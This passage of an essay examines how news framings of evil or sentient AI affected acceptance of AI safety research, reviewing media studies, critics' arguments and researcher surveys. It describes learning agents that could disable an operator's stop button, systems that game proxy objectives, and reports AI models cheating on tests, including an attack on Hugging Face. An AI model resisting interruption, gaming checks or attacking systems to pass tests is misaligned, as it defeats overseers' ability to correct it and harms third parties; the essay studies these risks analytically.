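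ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* made a subtler mistake. It reported that the signatories wanted robots to "do just what we tell them to", a plausible paraphrase of "do what we want" that misses the problem of instructions failing to capture what we want. The tile robot did just what its designers told it to do when it covered the dirt. ITPro's version didn't mention malice and still missed this problem, so the evil-robot framing was not the only obstacle to explaining goal misspecification.

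Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused CNET and the BBC of scaremongering, and pointed out that neither had quoted anyone who helped write the letter they were covering. Popular Science interviewed one contributor to that letter, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. He said that people often give AI systems fairly general goals, and that researchers want to ensure the systems "don't achieve their goals by something dramatically different than you could anticipate".

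That is a good short account of goal misspecification, and it appeared in an article meant to calm people. Popular Science used it to show that researchers had ordinary, near-term worries, and treated superintelligence as a theoretical question for a few specialists. A reader could easily have concluded that the worry about powerful systems came from Hollywood and that the worry about goals applied only to things like mortgage software. Debunking the evil robot did not necessarily leave people better informed about the argument for safety research.

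### The "kill switch" of June 2016

Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, who had both signed the letter, published "Safely Interruptible Agents" in 2016. The paper is about a side effect of stopping a machine that learns from experience. Their example is a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or bring in boxes from outside, which is more valuable. When it rains, an operator has to stop the robot and carry it back inside.

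Suppose a robot earns 6 points an hour for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching them from outside, but it rains half the time, and when it rains the operator interrupts the fetching and the robot earns nothing. Fetching then earns 5 points an hour on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its designers still want the boxes brought in. A more capable robot might learn to disable the button that the operator uses to stop it.

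Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods avoid this bias. Q-learning, a standard method, judges an action by the best action that could follow it rather than by what the operator forced the robot to do next, so interruptions need not distort what it eventually learns. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from the action the robot actually took next, so it must be modified to avoid the bias.

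The BBC's headline was "Google developing kill switch for AI", but operators can already cut the power to a robot. The paper was about keeping a learning system from acquiring a reason to resist them. The researchers had partly invited the image by writing about an operator pressing "the big red button". But the phrase "kill switch" brings to mind a machine that has turned on people, even in a story with no malice in it. It also makes the problem sound as if Google would soon solve it with a device.

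### Coverage since ChatGPT

Danger became a more common theme in news coverage of AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, covering the six months before and after the launch. The share of articles using the language of danger or risk rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Two people coded 400 sentences containing such language. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it.

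Some of the increase came from practical worries such as fraud and cheating in exams. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to about 30 percent. Chuan and colleagues had noticed the same vagueness in older coverage.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify the harms described in 12,385 articles published in six countries between 2022 and 2024. Among the American articles, 37 percent covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31 percent covered misuse by people, and 20 percent covered failures and safety problems in AI systems. The last category included both warnings from right-leaning outlets that AI might annihilate humankind and complaints from left-leaning outlets that ChatGPT's safeguards were easy to break.

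Headlines may be more alarming than articles. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 70,000 headlines for alarmist language. SuchScience, summarizing what appears to be the same research, reports that about 40 percent were negative and about 11 percent induced fear. Its examples of fear include a headline about AI stealing jobs, so the 11 percent covers more than killer robots.

These percentages can't be compared directly with those for 2014 to 2016, because each team measured something different. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) still describes the large-scale study of AI discourse as a relatively small field. One of the studies it reviews sorts AI news into four narratives, including one for existential risk but no separate one for malice. None of these studies, early or late, counted how often the press gave malice as the reason a machine would do harm.

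### Why rare stories could still matter

Many computer scientists remember the coverage as far worse than the counts suggest. Nieman Lab reports that they complain in private about negative stories that dwell on "killer robots". Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, called the belief that coverage was negative the "Terminator Syndrome" and tested it by running sentiment software on news from 1956 to 2018. They found no support for it. However, the software measured tone, and a story that is positive overall can still leave readers thinking of killer robots.

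The scientists and the counts may both be right. Most articles that mention AI are about business or products, and someone interested in AI risk would have read the minority that weren't. In Obozintsev's sample, 5 of the 21 Pandora's box stories, which are about runaway technology, referred to a fictional AI, compared with 4 of the other 43. The share among Pandora's box stories is much higher than the 4 in 1,000 that Imbrie and colleagues found, though 21 stories is a very small sample.

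The counts also covered only words, so they missed photographs of humanoid robots and the Terminator stills that Nieman Lab mentions. They relied heavily on The New York Times, too. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that it is the main source in six of the most comprehensive studies, whereas most people get their news from free websites. Tabloids, where one might expect to find more evil robots, are largely missing from the evidence on 2014 to 2016.

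Rare stories can also stay in people's minds. Fast summarized the New York Times study for general readers in HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, and wrote that there was some evidence that the more extreme views of AI play "an outsized role in the public imagination".

Obozintsev gave 176 students one of four versions of an article about software that recognises emotions, stressing its benefits, its dangers, both or neither. The version they read made no detectable difference to their opinions of AI, although those who read about both benefits and dangers felt somewhat more positive. But when she asked what came to mind when they heard about AI, most described a threat to humanity, whichever version they had read. One student answered, "How they may take over the world someday." Obozintsev attributes such ideas largely to films. Her subjects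 were students at one American university in 2018, and a single article cannot reproduce the effect of years of headlines.

If people already had these images in mind, a caption or a photograph could have been enough to evoke them, so the press may still have made safety research look silly, even though the counts are low. But better reporting might then have made less difference than its advocates hoped, because readers could have thought of the Terminator even while reading a perfect explanation of goal misspecification. This weakens the case that the press, rather than Hollywood, caused any delay.

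## The sentience framing and the argument it invited

In the sentience framing, AI becomes dangerous when a machine becomes conscious or acquires a will of its own. A conscious machine would have experiences, so it would feel like something to be that machine. Philosophers often use "sentience" more narrowly, to mean the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, but the public debate rarely distinguished it from consciousness.

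Stories often combine this framing with the evil-robot framing, but either can appear alone. Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), seems conscious and is affectionate. The robot in *Chappie* (2015) is conscious and behaves like a child. A machine could also be hostile without being conscious, like a robot programmed to kill every person it recognises. *Ex Machina* (2015) uses both framings: a programmer has to judge whether an android is conscious, and she later turns on him and her maker. In *Transcendence*, which Hawking and his co-authors mentioned at the start of their 2014 article, the powerful machine begins as a dying scientist's uploaded mind.

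Journalists also treated consciousness as the important threshold, as The Christian Science Monitor did when it called HAL sentient. Hackaday's *AI And The Ghost In The Machine* (2017) said that most laymen understand artificial intelligence to mean a machine with real thought and sentience, such as HAL. But the article also described a highly capable AI system that would not be sentient, so a technical writer could separate capability from sentience.

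The sentience framing made it easy to dismiss AI risk with a short argument:

1. A machine can go rogue only if it has a will.
2. A will requires consciousness.
3. Computers are not conscious and will not be soon.
4. So the risk is imaginary.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. Few people stated all of them, but several prominent critics relied on them.

### Searle, Ng and the Chamber of Commerce

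John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, came closest to giving the whole argument when he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes his main claim, that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle granted that it doesn't matter whether a computer that flies planes or wins at chess is conscious. But he thought that people who fear a malicious machine fear that it has real motives, and that real motives require consciousness.

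The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that Searle distinguished things that exist whatever anyone believes, such as mountains, from things that depend on people's attitudes, such as money. He thought computation was like money, because a machine's electrical states count as chess moves only when conscious people interpret them that way. On this view, making a computer faster brings it no closer to wanting anything. He also pointed out that a computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, whereas an artificial heart does. A program that models a brain might similarly fail to reproduce whatever makes the brain conscious, though Searle accepted that people might someday build a machine that does reproduce it.

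Ned O'Gorman, who wrote the Hedgehog Review article, objected that an artificial heart also reproduces only part of what a heart does. It doesn't grow stronger with exercise, for example. He thought simulating something differs from duplicating it only in degree.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made a more practical argument in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said computers were becoming more intelligent but that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to "sentience and consciousness". He added, "I don't see any path for the software we write to turn evil." The reporter still asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years.

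Ng's best point was that it was too early to work usefully on stopping AI from turning evil. He compared such work to fighting overpopulation on Mars, a problem that might be serious in hundreds of years. He also had evidence that human-level AI would need new ideas. Translation systems had processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people did.

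This was a reasonable argument about evil machines, but it did not apply to goal misspecification, which researchers could already study. Ng himself had defined inverse reinforcement learning with Russell in 2000. Less than two years after the interview, OpenAI published an example of a racing boat that scored points by going in circles.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, used the argument when the White House asked for public comments on AI in 2016. Its submission, in *OSTP AI RFI Responses*, attributed fears of rogue AI to the idea that machines can obtain sentience, which it described as "a will and consciousness of its own". The Chamber said that these fears "fundamentally misunderstand" AI and that AI operates within limits people set.

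The most defensible part of the submission is its claim that people should look for the human causes of harm, "whether through error or malicious intent". Giving an AI system the wrong objective is one such error, so the Chamber's dismissal of rogue AI did not rule out the researchers' actual concern. The Chamber also asked the government to support basic research into safety and bias. It opposed broad regulation and feared that misconceptions about AI would encourage it.

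The American Action Forum, a think tank that also opposed broad regulation, wrote in its submission that "AI" brings to mind Arnold Schwarzenegger and, more recently, Samantha from *Her*. But it listed an incorrectly specified objective among the known problems and noted that this could lead an AI system to cheat. Though there are only two of them, these submissions show that people could mention the popular images, reject them, and still take ordinary safety problems seriously.

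### Does a dangerous machine need a will?

The argument is weakest where it moves from "will" to "consciousness", because "will" can mean two things and neither meaning makes both premises true. A will in the sense of a felt desire may well require consciousness, but a machine can do harm without one. If "will" instead means a tendency to choose whatever actions lead to a certain result, a rogue machine probably does need one, but a chess program already has one without being conscious.

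Searle argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, because it wasn't conscious of its queen, its opponent or anything else. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) responds with a thought experiment in which a person is trapped on a giant chessboard and a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue could crush him. That person would care which moves the program tends to choose and how good they are, not whether it meets Searle's definition of a chess player.

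Russell had made the general reply in November 2014 in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a response to an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and comments on it. He wrote that the main worry was a machine's skill at making good decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He meant decisions that score well on an objective, which people presumably specify. If they leave out something they care about, better decisions can make the outcome worse.

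He explained this by pointing out that when a system optimises an objective that depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values.

For example, a hypothetical program sets two variables, a van driver's hours of driving and hours of rest, which must add up to 24. Its designers score it only on parcels delivered, and the driver delivers 10 in each hour of driving. Each hour of rest therefore lowers the score by 10, so the program schedules 24 hours of driving and no rest. It does this because the score leaves out the driver's exhaustion, not because it wants to exhaust him. If rest had no effect on deliveries, the score would not favor more or less of it, which is why Russell's claim holds often rather than always.

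Like Omohundro, Russell thought that a sufficiently capable system would prefer to keep existing and acquire resources. Searle could object that only something with a mind can prefer anything. MIRI responds that words such as "goal" and "belief" are convenient shorthand, and that one can describe the same system entirely by the outcomes it tends to produce.

In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million. This is good evidence that a machine can cause harm without malice. It is weaker evidence about machines going rogue, because the software did not try to stop anyone from correcting it. Omohundro's argument about shutdown addresses why a machine might resist correction, which would require foresight but not feelings.

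Lanier's essay, *The Myth Of AI*, had reached a conclusion like Searle's without relying on consciousness. He imagined cheap drones that people could print at home and use to kill. He argued that the danger would come from the drones, whether teenagers or an AI system sent them out, so society should control the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm. Controlling the drones is sensible, but the algorithm still matters, because police can arrest teenagers or deter them with the threat of prison, whereas an AI system might need a different response. Lanier also assumed that no algorithm was yet good enough to run such an attack.

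Some people accept that computers have no minds and still think AI is dangerous. Bostrom did not claim that a superintelligence would be conscious. According to MIRI, his definition was "noncommittal regarding qualia" (the felt qualities of experience), and he called the question of true intentionality irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle's review mentioned neither passage. Luciano Floridi, whose book *The 4th Revolution* Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, replied in a letter that digital systems cannot think or know. Floridi thought the pressing problem was what people's surroundings are "gradually enabling [these systems] to achieve".

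Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, takes a similar position today. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he writes that AI systems have no consciousness, feelings or underlying motivations. But he calls controlling something more capable than all of humanity "an immense challenge", and thinks it may become impossible if companies train systems to believe that they might be conscious and have rights. In his scenario, this could happen even if the systems only acted as though they were conscious.

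### Consciousness and long-range plans

A better version of the argument is that machines need consciousness to plan far ahead. A person can stick to a ten-year plan partly because she cares about how it turns out. A machine that cares about nothing might never form such a plan, or might abandon it when interrupted. Deep Blue planned moves within a game but nothing beyond it. If this view is right, unconscious machines could still cause accidents like Knight Capital's but would not spend years pursuing power.

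MIRI conceded that a machine might need consciousness to match the human ability to plan or to understand other minds. Nobody knows enough about what consciousness does for human beings to rule this out.

Even if planning requires consciousness, consciousness would matter to the risk because of the abilities that came with it, and people can observe those abilities directly. If a machine starts making and carrying out long plans, then either it is conscious or planning did not require consciousness, and it could be dangerous either way. MIRI compares this to bears. Whether bears are conscious matters for how people ought to treat them, but hikers can take sensible precautions without knowing.

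Recent behaviour by AI models also makes it harder to defend the view that planning requires consciousness. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests, and an attack like that normally takes planning. Either the models were conscious, which Searle would have denied, or that much planning is possible without consciousness. This doesn't settle the matter, because a cyberattack is still far from a plan that lasts for years.

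Someone who feels safe because machines aren't conscious also needs a way to find out when that changes. *Request for Proposals* (2026), from the donor adviser and grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, notes that no reliable method exists for determining whether an AI system is sentient. Waiting for a machine to become conscious before starting safety research would therefore have been a poor plan even if Searle was right about minds.

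### Money for research on machine consciousness

There is little sign that the sentience framing redirected money between 2014 and 2016 to research on machine consciousness, the field most likely to have benefited. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* describes a 2025 programme as the first large-scale funding call specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. In *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, Zach Freitas-Groff of Longview (posting as zdgroff, 2025) wrote that he had considered the area "seriously overlooked" for years.

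Some individual researchers may have received grants earlier, and neuroscientists who study consciousness in people had their own funders. But nothing suggests that this work took money from research on goal misspecification. One likely reason is that people who brought up consciousness usually did so to dismiss the danger. A donor who agreed with Ng that conscious machines might be centuries away had little reason to fund either the study of such machines or preparations for their revolt.

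The current funding is mostly for a different purpose, AI welfare, which is the study of whether AI systems have interests of their own and, if so, how people should treat them. Longview says it funds this work because AI systems may soon have morally relevant features such as sentience, and because people may wrongly attribute such features to them. Neither reason depends on a conscious machine turning against anyone.

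Longview launched the 2025 call with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. It later reported that about $2.5 million in vetted proposals still needed funding, according to a notice reproduced by Granted AI, a grants database. Longview's 2026 call offered typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million and research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year. Longview also supports the University of Toronto's Artificial Consciousness Initiative, a three-year pilot that began in fall 2026.

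AI companies have begun to pay for this work too. Anthropic hired a researcher to study AI welfare, and Longview reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind hired people in the area in the past year. The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on a much larger project, but that project is about how the brain produces conscious experience, thought and intelligent behaviour.

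Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, roughly estimates that the digital minds field still has fewer than 50 full-time workers and funding in the low millions of dollars, compared with a few thousand full-time researchers and a few hundred million dollars for AI safety.

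## How AI researchers responded

Well before the headlines of 2014, many AI researchers doubted that machines would escape human control. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, had a panel of experts review the idea. *AI Risk Skepticism* recounts that the panel reported "overall skepticism" about both runaway self-improvement and large-scale loss of control. From 2014, reporters kept asking researchers about killer robots. Some researchers dismissed the danger, and others tried to change the subject. Others took up safety problems while rejecting talk of superintelligence, and a few argued openly that the risk was real.

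### Brooks, Ng and Pinker

In November 2014, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* on Robohub. He called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering". He argued that a malevolent machine would need an intention to do harm and an understanding of human goals, and that deep learning provided neither. A program that can label pictures of cats, for example, doesn't know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in 30 years.

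Brooks used the Roomba as an example. Its sensor detects the sound of dirt rattling in the suction system, and the robot circles over the spot until the noise falls below a threshold. But it doesn't know that people or houses exist, and it treats a person like any other obstacle. He was right that such a machine can't be evil. However, the noise is only a proxy for dirt. If designers rewarded a more capable robot for reducing the noise, it might cover its own sensor, even if it didn't know what a house is.

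Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's and that people tended to predict it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. He concluded that everyone was guessing. That is a fair criticism of people who expected AI soon, but it applies equally to his own estimate that malevolent AI was probably centuries away.

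In December 2014, the World Economic Forum published an article by two people who expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They still wanted safety research to start, because they thought making such systems safe would take several decades.

Andrew Ng kept using his comparison with overpopulation on Mars. Fortune (2016) reported that in March 2016 he applied it to killer robots and said he didn't object to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it". In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he applied it to "evil superintelligence" and added that people hadn't even landed on Mars yet. His underlying claim in both cases was about priorities.

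In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Steven Pinker, a psychologist rather than an AI researcher, objected that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal and doesn't determine what the goal is. In his view, some people want to dominate others because natural selection shaped humans that way.

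Safety researchers could accept all of this. If intelligence doesn't determine goals, a very capable system can have bad ones. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot resists shutdown without wanting to dominate anyone.

Unlike Brooks and Ng, Pinker also addressed goal misspecification directly. He described the worry that a system might pursue one goal, such as obtaining energy, so cleverly that it overrode another, such as human safety. He thought engineers would prevent this with the common sense they apply to table saws, because progress was slow enough for people to correct faults at every stage. So he and the safety researchers disagreed mainly about whether gradual correction would be enough. AI companies have since had years to correct faults this way, but their models still cheat on tests.

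### Countering the killer robot

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, wanted researchers to shape the coverage rather than react to it. He spoke on a panel called "Who Speaks for AI" at the 2015 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). In his statement, *Don’t think of a Killer Robot* (Kambhampati, 2015), he complained that much of the public debate was about "stopping evil AI". He blamed people outside the field and "over-the-top reporting", but also his colleagues. Much of the coverage around that year's conference was about autonomous weapons, which AI researchers had themselves publicised.

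His remedy was to emphasize the benefits of AI instead of dwelling on "possible safety and security issues". The organisers of the 2016 conference chose "Human-Aware AI" as its theme. Kambhampati said a theme about stopping the risks of AI might have suited the media's preoccupation better, but they had deliberately picked one that drew attention to people and machines working together.

Organisers of a major conference considered newspaper coverage and moved their theme away from risk, which is unusually direct evidence that the press influenced a scientific decision. It is much weaker evidence that safety research suffered. A theme does not decide which papers a conference accepts, and a robot that works well with people has to infer what they want, which is also the aim of value learning. Still, Kambhampati's advice grouped safety research with evil robots as topics that researchers should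 talk about less.

The special interest group on AI of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, made a similar complaint to the White House in 2016. In its submission, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces in part, the group objected that the media relied on science fiction and "the opinions of celebrity non-experts". It warned about exaggerated optimism as well as fear, because people who overestimated AI might use it carelessly, and their disappointment could produce a backlash against AI research.

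### Safety engineering without superintelligence

In AAAI's submission to the White House, Stephen Smith wrote that research was "urgently needed" to make AI methods safer and more robust, and he asked the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". He also said that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence. In his view, Bostrom's book had put the idea forward, and prominent people from other fields had reinforced it in the media. He argued that AI research should not be "curtailed because of false perceptions of threat".

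The submission therefore requested money for safety research while rejecting the most famous argument for it. It even covered part of the problem of goal misspecification. Smith wrote that AI systems must act on values that match those of their users and society, and that it was "still not clear" how to build such values into a machine.

He disagreed with people like Russell about how unusual the problem was. The submission treats loss of control of AI as "no different" from loss of control of other autonomous systems, so engineers could borrow existing methods. It names speed and scale as the main difficulties, as in automated trading, where programs make decisions faster than people can check them. This describes the Knight Capital accident well, but it doesn't cover a system that, unlike an ordinary autopilot, has a reason to prevent people from correcting it.

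Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Eric Horvitz, a former president, had taken a similar position in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015). They doubted that machines would suddenly become superintelligent, and concentrated on risks such as software bugs and cyberattacks. But they also described a "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, a form of goal misspecification in which a system follows instructions too literally. Their example was a self-driving car that might drive at a dangerous speed after its passenger asks to reach the airport as quickly as possible.

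X, Google's research laboratory for ambitious projects, told the White House that the topics in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were the right technical challenges. By mid-2016, researchers and companies could support work on reward hacking without mentioning superintelligence.

### Researchers who argued that the risk was real

Russell was the most prominent AI researcher to defend the whole argument in public. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* collected statements from others, including David McAllester, whose work had influenced the algorithms in the chess computer Deep Blue. McAllester thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves. The essay selected people because they were worried, so it shows that some experts were concerned, but not how many.

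Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, a leading figure in deep learning, wrote to the White House that AI systems would eventually need to learn what people want without specific rules. He suggested that public funding could help researchers start this work before serious problems occurred.

Thousands of people signed the January 2015 open letter, but their signatures are harder to interpret. Signing took little effort, and the letter did not mention superintelligence. Researchers who signed were willing to support "robust and beneficial" AI in public, but they did not necessarily accept Bostrom's argument or intend to work on it.

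Some experts used film robots to dismiss the subject. Stanford's hundred-year study of AI stated in a 2016 report that "unlike in the movies, there is no race of superhuman robots" on the horizon. Russell, in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, found it surprising that AI researchers now claimed superhuman AI was impossible. His argument requires neither robots nor a race of machines, so the film comparison does not address it.

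### What Etzioni's survey showed

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a contributor to the Stanford report, tried to settle the matter by asking experts. In March 2016, AAAI sent his one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, who are normally chosen for at least ten years of important contributions. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), 80 fellows (41 percent) replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent answered never.

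That September, Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that measure more than nine in ten of the fellows agreed with him.

Russell was among the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about a threat to humanity. They argued that people can expect superintelligence in 50 years and still fear it, just as they can worry about climate change that will do most of its damage later. They also noted that the same numbers could support the headline that 75 percent of experts think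 superintelligent AI is inevitable.

They also argued that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Bostrom himself thought that experts put too little probability on it arriving late. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither Bostrom nor Russell believed superintelligence was a threat.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the inference, but their evidence had limits. They cited Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Among the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. "On balance bad" includes outcomes far short of extinction. Only 31 percent of everyone invited answered, compared with 64 percent of the delegates at a conference on general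 AI, so enthusiasts were more willing to take part. The figure for the most cited researchers excludes those delegates, but people who found the subject silly may still have ignored the questionnaire.

Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he still differed with Dafoe and Russell on many details. But he agreed with their complaint that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. They had written that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". Both sides rejected the evil-robot and sentience framings but still disagreed about the risk, so more accurate reporting would not have ended the dispute.

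### What machine learning researchers thought in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had already asked the question that Etzioni left out, in a much larger survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) responded. Respondents read an excerpt from Russell's November 2014 argument about incomplete objectives and then answered three questions about it.

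| Question about Russell's argument | Answers in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Does it point at an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%, not important 19%, moderately important 31%, important 34%, among the most important in the field 5% |
| How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems? | Much less 22%, less 41%, equally 28%, more 7%, much more 1.4% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems? | Much easier 7%, easier 19%, equally hard 42%, harder 23%, much harder 10% |

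Seventy percent of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important, so few of them dismissed it as science fiction. But 63 percent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. In effect, most of them agreed with Ng about priorities, even though the description they had just read was about an AI's objectives rather than malevolent robots.

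The survey helps test the delay claim because it comes fairly close to showing how researchers would have responded to the argument without the killer robots. When they read it in Russell's own words, most found it reasonable but still wanted to work on something else. The test is imperfect because they had already seen two years of headlines, and one excerpt might not undo the impression those had left. Many researchers apparently thought that somebody should do this work, though not necessarily them. Nearly half wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, while about one in eight wanted less.

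The researchers who answered the survey were less experienced and less cited, on average, than those who didn't. Respondents averaged about 2,740 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with about 4,530 citations and 11.1 years for a sample of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, but they mean that senior researchers were underrepresented. Senior researchers choose which students to take and help decide which papers to publish, so their opinions mattered more to anyone thinking of entering the field.

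Researchers concerned about AI might also have been more likely to reply, although the invitation did not mention the survey's content, which should have limited this bias. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, gives further evidence against this bias from the 2023 round. About 95 percent of people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole group, 5 percent. Grace writes that some people do avoid the survey because of their opinions, but a tiny informal poll suggested that they make up at most about a tenth of non-respondents.

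Dietterich argues instead, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The survey's question about Russell's argument has a related weakness. It presented his case without a critic's reply, which probably made the problem look more important. The low priority respondents gave the problem is therefore more striking.

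Grace put Russell's argument to researchers again in 2023, when the survey covered six publication venues, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15 percent. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 54 percent put the problem in one of the top two categories of importance, up from 39 percent in 2016. The share who considered it harder than other problems rose from 33 to 57 percent. Yet respondents still did not generally think working on it was more valuable than working on other problems. Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were still to come.

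### Karnofsky's 25 conversations

In the spring of 2016, Holden Karnofsky and his colleagues at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, requested 35 confidential conversations with AI and machine learning researchers they did not know well, and held 25. About three quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. The staff made a special effort to find critics. Such conversations can show how researchers talk about AI risk when a funder asks for their help, which a survey can't.

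They met only a couple of highly skeptical researchers, fewer than they had expected. Most of the researchers seemed to support the funder's general aims, although they had spent little time on the subject. A few well-known researchers who Karnofsky thought might be highly skeptical declined to talk.

If all ten missing conversations had been with strong skeptics, adding the couple of strong skeptics Karnofsky did meet would make about 12 out of 35, or roughly a third. That assumption is extreme, since busy people miss meetings for many reasons. It is harder to allow for the politeness of the other researchers, who were talking to someone about to give away money in their field and could agree that safety was a worthy cause without giving anything up.

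### Stigma or career incentives

If ridicule was keeping researchers away from safety research, many of them would probably have valued it in private but avoided it in public. If ordinary career incentives were responsible, researchers would probably have mildly approved of the work, known little about it, and become more interested once somebody offered money.

*AI Risk Skepticism* quotes published writing that ridiculed safety concerns as "crypto-religious", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "mental masturbation". It also reports that senior researchers contacted researchers who had written a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, because they feared the paper would harm future funding of AI research. This was pressure to keep quiet, motivated by concern about funding rather than embarrassment.

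The rest of the evidence mostly favours incentives. In the confidential survey, only 8 percent of respondents thought work on Russell's problem was more valuable than other work, so few were hiding a strong private interest. Karnofsky thought the field offered little incentive, "culturally and institutionally", to engage with potential risks. The cultural part may include fear of looking foolish. But he also noted that many strong academics had applied for the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015. This was a few months after the most lurid headlines, so whatever stigma existed did not stop them from putting their names on an application.

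Many AI researchers have also remained unfamiliar with safety arguments even after the ridicule faded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard name for Omohundro's argument about shutdown and resources. Many who shared the concern therefore didn't know one of the central arguments for it, probably because their own work never required them to learn it. Embarrassment is an unlikely explanation, since they endorsed the concern openly.

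Researchers now discuss the danger far more freely. In September 2026, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) that Paul Christiano of Anthropic saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Sandle described a survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The main reason for this change is probably that AI systems are much more capable, so it is weak evidence of how much stigma mattered ten years earlier.

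Ridicule could still have mattered to a minority. If the 2016 respondents were typical, about 130 of the 1,634 authors (8 percent) thought Russell's problem deserved more work than other problems did. They would have been a large addition to a field with two established institutes, and losing even a few dozen of them to embarrassment would have slowed it. But public warnings could also attract newcomers. Rahtz (2017) published an essay, *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?*, in the newsletter of the same ACM group that had complained about science fiction. He describes entering AI two years earlier with simple excitement. Warnings from economists, philosophers and the mass media gradually made him uneasy, and he spent months trying to find out whether they were right.

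## Who paid for safety research, for what, and why

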